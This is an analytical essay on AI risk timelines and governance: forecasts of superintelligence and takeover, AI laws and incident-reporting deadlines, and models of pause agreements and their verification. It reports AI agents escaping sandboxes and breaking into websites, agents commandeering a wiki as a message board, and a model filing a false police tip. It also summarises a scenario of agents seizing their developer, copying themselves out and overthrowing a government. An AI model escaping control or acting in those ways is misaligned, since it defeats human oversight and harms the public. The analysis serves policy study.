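Varying each time separately can miss dangerous combinations. If time-to-action and the effect lag are both at the slow ends of their ranges, the response finishes in month 38, although neither causes a problem by itself. A second round should vary the times in pairs, starting with pairs that the same cause could delay.

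### Dangers without precedent

Some people object that an unprecedented danger has no reference class. No government has ever had to contain an AI system more capable than its own experts, so the history of asbestos rules might seem irrelevant.

Existing institutions usually handle new dangers. Legislatures, agencies and courts have track records, and their procedures take time whatever the subject. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005 and called it useful for one-off projects such as stadiums and museums. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes a "uniqueness bias", planners' tendency to see their own project as more unusual than it is, and cites research in which managers with this view performed significantly worse. Often a project is new to the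 people working on it, but someone elsewhere has done something similar.

This reply works for the time-to-decision and part of the time-to-action, but not for the effect lag, which depends on the danger itself, or for recognition, since an institution may have no practice noticing a new kind of harm. Stadiums are also an imperfect comparison, because every city that builds one can draw on roughly the same construction industry.

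A better version of the objection is that governments might respond to an extraordinary danger much faster than usual. In 2020, governments that usually take years to write a rule closed much of their economies within weeks. An analyst can account for this by combining two reference classes, one of ordinary responses and one of emergency responses.

Suppose the window is 3 years. OSHA finished 10 of its 58 standards, or 17%, within that time. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the government will treat the danger as an emergency, and that it would then have an 80% chance of finishing in time. Both of these figures are invented. If it otherwise has OSHA's 17% chance, its overall chance of finishing in time is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 17%, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of being late. Someone who puts the chance of an emergency response at 60% gets a 45% chance of being late. The two people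 can investigate their disagreement by checking how often governments have treated similar warnings as emergencies before the harm was obvious.

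## How much time AI development leaves for a response

Estimates of how soon AI could do irreversible harm vary widely. In November 2026, some researchers saw a serious chance that people would lose control of AI within a year, while others expected AI to automate all work around 2040 or much later. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about the speed of progress, and partly because they are predicting different events, each of which leaves a different amount of time to respond.

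### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. According to *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months over six years and has recently been doubling closer to every four. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. METR's estimates have wide margins of error, and it changed its method in January 2026.

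In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the previous year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to what a model could do in the world.

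If the estimate is roughly right, any response window calculated from the older trend is too long. Suppose a dangerous capability was six years away at the old pace. At double that pace, it is three years away. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it is two years away, because the first year brings two years' worth of progress and the second brings four. A government that needs 30 months to respond would be in time if it had three years, but six months late if it had two.

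### Forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, used to lead the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he called an AI takeover a high risk within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke as a private citizen and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, by which he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

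Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A constant risk of about 21% a year would produce that total, which is consistent with his estimate that the one-year risk is significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%.

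Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can greatly speed up AI research without more chips or data. Better models might use the same computers more efficiently to produce still better models, and ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude that such a loop is likely soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate afterwards. Both think that even Erdil's lower probability is high enough to justify a serious plan.

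The full version of this loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, is called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving AI research but argues that this won't lead to a sudden take-off.

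| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | superintelligence, if nobody slows down | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | machines outperform humans at every task | median 2047 |
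| The same survey | full automation of labour | median 2116 |

The survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues, who note that rewording a question about the same event can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The two survey questions sound similar, but the second also requires businesses to adopt the machines, and its median is 69 years later. A date given for "advanced AI" without naming the event could therefore be off by decades, even among people who agree about the technology.

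A government that planned around Erdil's median of 2040, 13 years away, could act too late. Erdil also sees a one-in-five chance of a far earlier event that could make some responses impossible.

Some sceptics reject short timelines. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that many key innovations are missing. If so, there would be a long time to respond, but the argument includes no date or probability that a planner could use.

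### What the forecasting record can support

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

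In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many people dismissed the article as company leaders' hype, but its figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

This record is a good reason to distrust estimates of a long window that rest mainly on forecasters' expectations of slow progress. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is near. Todd scored forecasts that could be checked within 18 months, but later milestones may depend on advances that today's benchmarks don't test, such as the innovations Newport thinks are missing. The errors also weren't independent. One cause, such as an unexpectedly effective training method, could make dozens of forecasts too low at once, so the misses may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence.

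One well-known forecast, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. Kokotajlo and others published this detailed scenario in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. At those rates, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 32 to 37 months. That delay could decide whether a law is in place in time, but it is small compared with the 13 years between 2027 and 2040.

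The scenario's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them sharply forward. By November 2026 they expected AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The main reason for the latest change was METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the new dates don't independently confirm that estimate, and any flaw in it also affects them.

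### The case that there is time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that institutions can adapt as AI develops. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without becoming something like a separate species.

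Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool on a large scale is diffusion. Diffusion usually takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Most of the effects on society occur during this stage, so governments have decades to observe and correct problems.

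The argument also gives a reason not to act too early. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, limiting powerful models to a few approved companies would concentrate power in those companies. In option-value terms, the precaution has significant downsides and is hard to reverse, while waiting provides information.

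Software engineering offers some support for expecting gradual change. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but Narayanan observed in September 2026 that they release software only moderately faster and that the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, leaving people the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. Human judgement would then limit the pace, which he welcomes because it gives people repeated chances for oversight.

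But adoption has been fast by some measures. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems each week by early 2026. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share of people using it was probably still below 10%. These figures weaken the argument about institutions for harms that need only a large number of users, such as fraud. They don't refute it, because user counts are little evidence of how deeply a hospital or a bank has changed.

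In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) has since said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop could break the balance that keeps people in control, and he recommended it as a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. He isn't very worried about it, partly because he thinks bottlenecks outside the laboratory would still hold AI back, but his position now allows for a danger that slow adoption wouldn't delay.

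### Dangers that come before adoption

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from Christiano in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built them and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government. The scenario does not require other organisations, such as law firms or hospitals, to adopt AI first. Christiano thinks it could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

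Leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those they release, as Bengio and colleagues note. A government that watches only the products on sale may therefore underestimate how far development has gone.

There is some evidence that AI agents can do harm before any customer uses them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which agents escaped restricted software environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. One happened during a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents show that containment can fail during testing, but they are very far from showing that agents could defeat a company's efforts to regain control, let alone a government's.

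The two sides are therefore estimating different windows:

| | Harm through wide adoption | Harm from inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The window closes when | a harmful use has become too entrenched to undo | a system escapes its developer's control for good |
| Its length depends mainly on | how fast organisations change | how fast models improve and how well the developer contains them |
| Early evidence comes from | workplaces, markets and accidents among users | internal tests and incidents |
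| Suggested length | decades | possibly 6 to 12 months |

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*. That may be true of their views of the future, but some policies don't require choosing between them. A government could give schools or employers years to adapt and still require AI companies to monitor their own agents now. Evidence of slow adoption in law firms doesn't show how long that monitoring can wait.

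Slow institutions also affect both how much time society has to respond and how long the response takes. If organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, society has longer to respond to the harms of adoption. But regulators are organisations too, so their response can also be slow. When the danger comes from a laboratory, that slowness delays the response without giving society any more time.

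### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. They added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024.

Two American states moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

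| Rules | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Apply from | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | about 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | about 22 months |
| EU, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | about 51 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2028 | about 87 months |

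The last row includes a one-year postponement. The original Act applied these rules, which cover products such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027. Legislators also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The time-to-action therefore changed even after a binding decision, and an analyst who had relied on the original dates would have been wrong by 12 to 16 months.

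The 12-month figure for SB 53 understates how long California took, because it leaves out an earlier, stricter bill. The legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took 23 months to bring a safety law for advanced AI into force. SB 53 also requires less of companies than the EU's rules for high-risk systems do, which probably made agreement easier.

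The dates don't include the time the requirements take to affect risks. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to tell in detail what effect the new EU and Californian requirements would have.

They also note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, the tasks that models can do become about three times as long during a legislative process like SB 53's, nine times as long during one like the RAISE Act's and 160 times as long during one like the EU's for general-purpose models. With a four-month doubling time, the first two figures become 8 and 45. Neither trend is reliable over four years, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but the calculation illustrates how much models could change before a law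 applies.

This mismatch weakens some laws more than others. A rule about a particular technique can be out of date before it takes effect, whereas a duty to report serious incidents covers whatever models exist at the time. But a reporting duty reduces the danger only if someone acts on the reports.

### Reporting deadlines and a two-month delay

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both periods start once the developer knows of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one.

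An incident in July 2026 shows why the starting point matters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

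The two-month delay was about four times California's reporting limit and 20 times New York's, but neither deadline would necessarily have shortened it. If Anthropic had taken 58 days to notice the tip and two more to report it, it would still have met New York's 72-hour deadline. The state laws probably wouldn't have covered the incident anyway, because they concern much more serious harm.

In another case, the delay seems to have come after detection. Moody reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about the takeover many months before it became public. A reporting deadline could have removed most of that delay if the law had covered the incident. The Philadelphia case may have needed better monitoring instead.

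Public-health officials avoid this ambiguity by setting separate targets for detecting an outbreak and notifying the authorities. The two states' deadlines cover only notification, and many countries have less in place than that. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

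### Could a new law arrive in time?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it is too early to give up on legislation. They accept that the prospects for federal legislation look poor if only a few months remain, but point out that Congress can move fast when it wants to. They are more hopeful about the states. On 18 November, California released a report commissioned by Governor Newsom that recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

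At SB 53's pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a little over a year after the November forecasts. The legislature could pass it sooner, and a two-thirds vote in each house could bring it into force as soon as the governor signed it. But a shutdown power is more contentious than a reporting duty, and the state would also need staff who could recognise an emergency and a way to check that a company had complied. A reasonable slower estimate is therefore two years.

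The next table combines those two response times with the forecasts. It assumes a constant hazard rate for each forecast.

| Forecast | AI arrives before a 12-month response | AI arrives before a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 in 3 within a year | 33% | 56% |
| Kokotajlo: taken as 50% before 2029 | 28% | 49% |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | 10% | 19% |

The table gives a rough chance that a law meant to be in place before such an AI exists would be late, though the forecasters aren't describing exactly the same event. The chance is substantial even on the figures of Erdil, who thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Narayanan's view would imply a lower chance, but he hasn't put a probability on the discontinuity that he treats as an exception. These figures aren't probabilities of catastrophe, because developers might keep such an AI under control. Christiano's estimate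 of the risk of a takeover within a year, for example, is well below his estimate for superintelligence.

Taking a year longer raises the chance that the law will be late by 23 percentage points under Christiano's forecast and 9 under Erdil's. Whether that justifies hurrying depends on how much harm the law would prevent and how much worse a rushed version would be, neither of which can be inferred from Erdil's median of 2040.

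Companies could complete some responses sooner than a legislature could. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because a rival could otherwise steal the algorithms and race ahead when the companies slow down for safety. Constantin reports his view that both OpenAI and Anthropic recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems, and that fixing security would take months at least, possibly 6 to 12.

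At a constant takeover risk of 10% a year, the chance of a takeover during that work is between 5% and 10%. At the 21% a year implied by his three-year figure, it is between 11% and 21%. A pause during the repairs would presumably lower the risk. Even with better security, someone would still have to recognise that a system was becoming uncontrollable and stop it in time. Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for that.

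## How long a pause agreement leaves to answer a breach

A country that pauses its own AI companies doesn't stop anyone else's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. By that estimate, the United States would need an agreement to pause for longer without losing its lead.

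*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, describes a pause agreement. The US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

A pause agreement between two countries is safe for both only if each can discover a secret breach by the other and respond before the other gains a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much time they have to do so. In Gan's model, this time shrinks even while both countries comply, so an agreement that works in its first year can fail in its second.

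### Why catching up gets faster during a pause

In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. Both keep adding chips and data centres during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it could double every year if research resumed.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already developed. Its speed is

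a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × (F − B).

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as computing power increases, and rises with φ, because better models help with research. The second term is diffusion, which each month closes a share δ, about 10.6%, of the gap between the leader's capability, F, and the follower's, B. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

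A simplified version with constant research speeds shows why a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up. Suppose it gains one unit of capability a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, and the gap is six units. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month, so it slows down. If G is the gap, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

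Here δG is 0.8, so δ is 0.133 and T is about 12 months.

After 24 months of a pause that both countries respect, the gap is still six units. But computing power has grown 16-fold, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast. Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 in the formula gives a catch-up time of 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 5.74 months.

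If the follower starts cheating in month d of the pause, the time left to detect it is

w(d) = T(d) − ℓ,

where ℓ is the implementation delay, the time the leader needs to restart its own development. Gan calls w the "response window". It is narrower than the window as defined at the start, which corresponds to the whole catch-up time T.

A fixed detection deadline therefore becomes too late as the pause goes on. Detecting a breach within ten months is fast enough at the start, but a follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up in 8.61 months.

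### Why the agreement fails at month 18.9

More monitoring could make up for a shorter window, but it costs money. In the model, inspectors detect a breach at random, at a rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they detect it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without an answer. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

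m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, deterring a breach takes a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
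|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1, than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would agree to fund them.

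In this model, deterring a breach takes much less monitoring than reliably detecting one. At the start of the pause, the monitoring required for deterrence has only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that feared a single successful breach would want more. Raising the chance to 90% would take 0.19 findings a month, about 3.5 times the rate either country would pay for.

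Restarting also protects the leader's position but does not make the world safer, because it returns both countries to the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Which assumptions change the date

The next table shows how the last month in which the agreement can hold depends on Gan's assumptions. The planned pause lasts 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
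| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower catches up in 9.1 months at the start | 8.0 |
| The follower catches up in 7.6 months at the start | 2.5 |
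| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8, because by then the pause has only 4.2 months left. The follower would need longer than that to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it.

Each month of implementation delay takes about four months off the period in which a breach can still be answered in time, because the catch-up time shrinks by about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. The main result assumes that there is no delay, that every finding is true, and that both governments accept it. Inspectors would sometimes find ambiguous evidence, and a three-month argument about what it meant would, by interpolation, end the period for answering a breach at about month 7.

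The AI Futures Project supplied the inputs for how long full-speed development takes (18 months), the follower's lag and catch-up time, and the risk of catastrophe (75%). It gives those figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, also as illustrations. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

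The estimated catch-up time matters far more than the length of full-speed development. If the follower relies more on its own research, and so catches up in seven or eight months instead of the estimated "about a year", the agreement fails almost immediately.

A pause agreement can fail to hold when the risk from a race is either very high or low. The payoffs above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan instead used the risks that follow from the AI Futures Project's 75% figure, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Lowering the 75% to 25% makes the threat believable, but preventing a race is then worth less, and the countries won't pay for enough monitoring beyond month 0.1.

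The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of these dates. It appears in every version Gan tried in which the countries have any time to respond. The window shrinks because computing power grows while capabilities stay fixed.

The shrinking window matters more if a temporary lead can be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains nothing decisive by cheating if all that matters is who reaches that level first. But being overtaken would matter a great deal if the follower could use its temporary lead to disable the leader's data centres, for example.

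### Whether a year's delay is enough for safety research

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator in one country acting alone can promise limits on both risk and delay. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the time a rival needs to catch up allows another 12, so the regulator has 30 months.

The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which the average wait for a catastrophe is about 11 days. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If companies devoted all their computing power to it, each halving would take 2.9 months. If a is the productivity of safety research relative to the paper's fitted value, the minimum time is

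ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / (0.236 × a) = 17.2 / a months.

At the fitted productivity, the research takes at least 17.2 months, which fits easily within 30. At half that productivity, it takes at least 34.4 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. Satisfying both is possible only if productivity is at least 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30).

Productivity above 0.57 of the fitted value doesn't guarantee success, because a company that devotes everything to safety research can't also build the final model. The paper describes a plan that does both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Companies do only safety research for the first 12 months. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Customers get no service from that computing power for 30 months, which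 loses 13% of the value of five years of service. The paper doesn't show whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan inferred the fitted value from the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. A regulator who accepts the 0.57 threshold is therefore comparing two unknown numbers.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the rival can catch up. If the rival needed six months instead of 12, the regulator would have 24 months, and the threshold would rise to 0.72. If an agreement allowed 24 months of delay, the threshold would fall to 0.41. Lowering the 75% risk to 25%, 10% or 5% doesn't change the threshold, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, a 25% risk would require only about 10.5 months of safety research.

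### How long verification tools take to build

Halving the cost of monitoring has a large effect in Gan's model, so it matters how soon better tools could be ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. MIRI, the research institute that published their report, repeats that estimate in its *Summary* (2026).

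These inspections show where chips are, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify now or soon how computing power is divided between training and use. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic, because they assume a well-resourced government is trying to deceive the inspectors. One of their more promising options is a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its work. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Most of the other methods they considered also need years of research.

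Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use and staff interviews are fairly simple, but how well either works depends on whether people tell the truth. Devices attached to chips, and security features built into chips, could provide stronger evidence, but cheats will probably be able to get around both until researchers make substantial progress. The paper lists the technical problems but does not predict when anyone will solve them.

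*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a shorter figure, recommending checks that governments could introduce within about a year. But it included only methods that met this limit, so the figure isn't evidence that verification generally takes a year. The checks are also meant to catch smuggled chips, which is easier than verifying a pause.

| Tool | Estimated time until ready | What it can check |
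|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | almost none | where declared chips are |
| Whistleblower programmes | almost none | any breach that staff know about and report |
| Selected export checks | about 1 year | whether chips reach forbidden buyers |
| Secure processors added to chips | under 2 years, plus installation | what the chips are doing |

These times start when the work begins, not when an estimate is published. Nearly two years after Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the AI Futures Project still listed hardware for verifying international agreements among the things that needed to be developed.

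In Gan's example, a two-year project to halve the cost of monitoring, started on the first day of the pause, would finish about five months after the agreement failed. To finish in time, engineers would have to start at least five months before the pause, and earlier still to allow for installation. Harack (2025) likewise argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that doing research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

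Governments could start a pause without these tools, but it would be more disruptive. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could, with little preparation, require its own companies to pause. It says an unprepared international pause might require each country to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips.

### Doubts about whether a pause could work

Inspections can reveal secrets as well as breaches. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, each extra assurance may expose valuable information, while hiding that information leaves doubts that opponents of the deal can exploit. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the loss of secrets. If that loss effectively doubled the cost of monitoring, the agreement in the example could never start.

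Lawfare describes a possible way for one country to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. This could reduce the loss of secrets from declared data centres, but it wouldn't reveal undeclared ones.

Even supporters of a pause disagree about how much a country could hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. During a full pause, though, open projects make no progress, so even a slow covert project gains on them. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the scenario's authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

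Gan assumes that a cheating follower runs its normal research programme. If the follower could hide only 1% of its computing power, its own research would run at a tenth of the usual speed under the square-root rule. The simplified formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12 at the start of the pause, assuming the follower could still learn from the leader at the usual rate. Chip tracking could therefore lengthen the catch-up time even if it missed some chips.

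But verification alone can't stop a country from cheating, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. Someone still has to act on evidence of a breach, and the leader in Gan's model always does so at once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario similarly assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would.

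Proposals also differ on how long a pause should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt dangerous development until it can proceed safely, however long that takes. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, *AI 2040* rejects a permanent pause because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades. Gan's model supports this worry if computing power keeps growing, because the catch-up time then falls towards zero.

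### Doubts about whether a pause is desirable

A pause that collapses could leave the world in more danger than before. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could make development very fast once an agreement ends. At Gan's growth rate, computing power would increase 64-fold during a 36-month pause, making research eight times as fast at the same level of capability.

The benefit of a pause that holds is also uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month pause with continued safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, assuming the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes development safely. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%.

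Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Even a much smaller risk could justify a pause, though the case for one weakens as the risk falls.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that making AI safer doesn't have to mean slowing it down. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. That approach is compatible with preparing for a pause, but it depends on how long the preparations take. If verification hardware takes two years to build and install, a government that waits for clear evidence before starting will have to wait two more years before a well-verified pause is possible.

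## Ways to shorten the response or lengthen the window

Building verification hardware before anyone needs it shortens a later response. Governments can prepare in other ways too, and the most useful preparation depends on which stage of the response would otherwise be slow.

| Preparation | What it shortens | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | recognition lag and time-to-decision | effort to agree on it, and some unnecessary responses | people dispute whether events have met the condition |
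| Standing legal authority | time-to-decision | a power that officials can abuse | a court blocks it, or the official hesitates |
| Funds approved in advance | time-to-action | money that other programmes could have used | the conditions for releasing it don't fit the emergency |
| Rehearsed plan | time-to-action | staff time, again after every major change | planners prepared for a different danger |
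| Automatic rule | time-to-decision, almost to zero | false alarms take effect without a human check | companies learn to stay just below the threshold |

None of these shortens the effect lag. If a measure works too slowly, officials need a different one.

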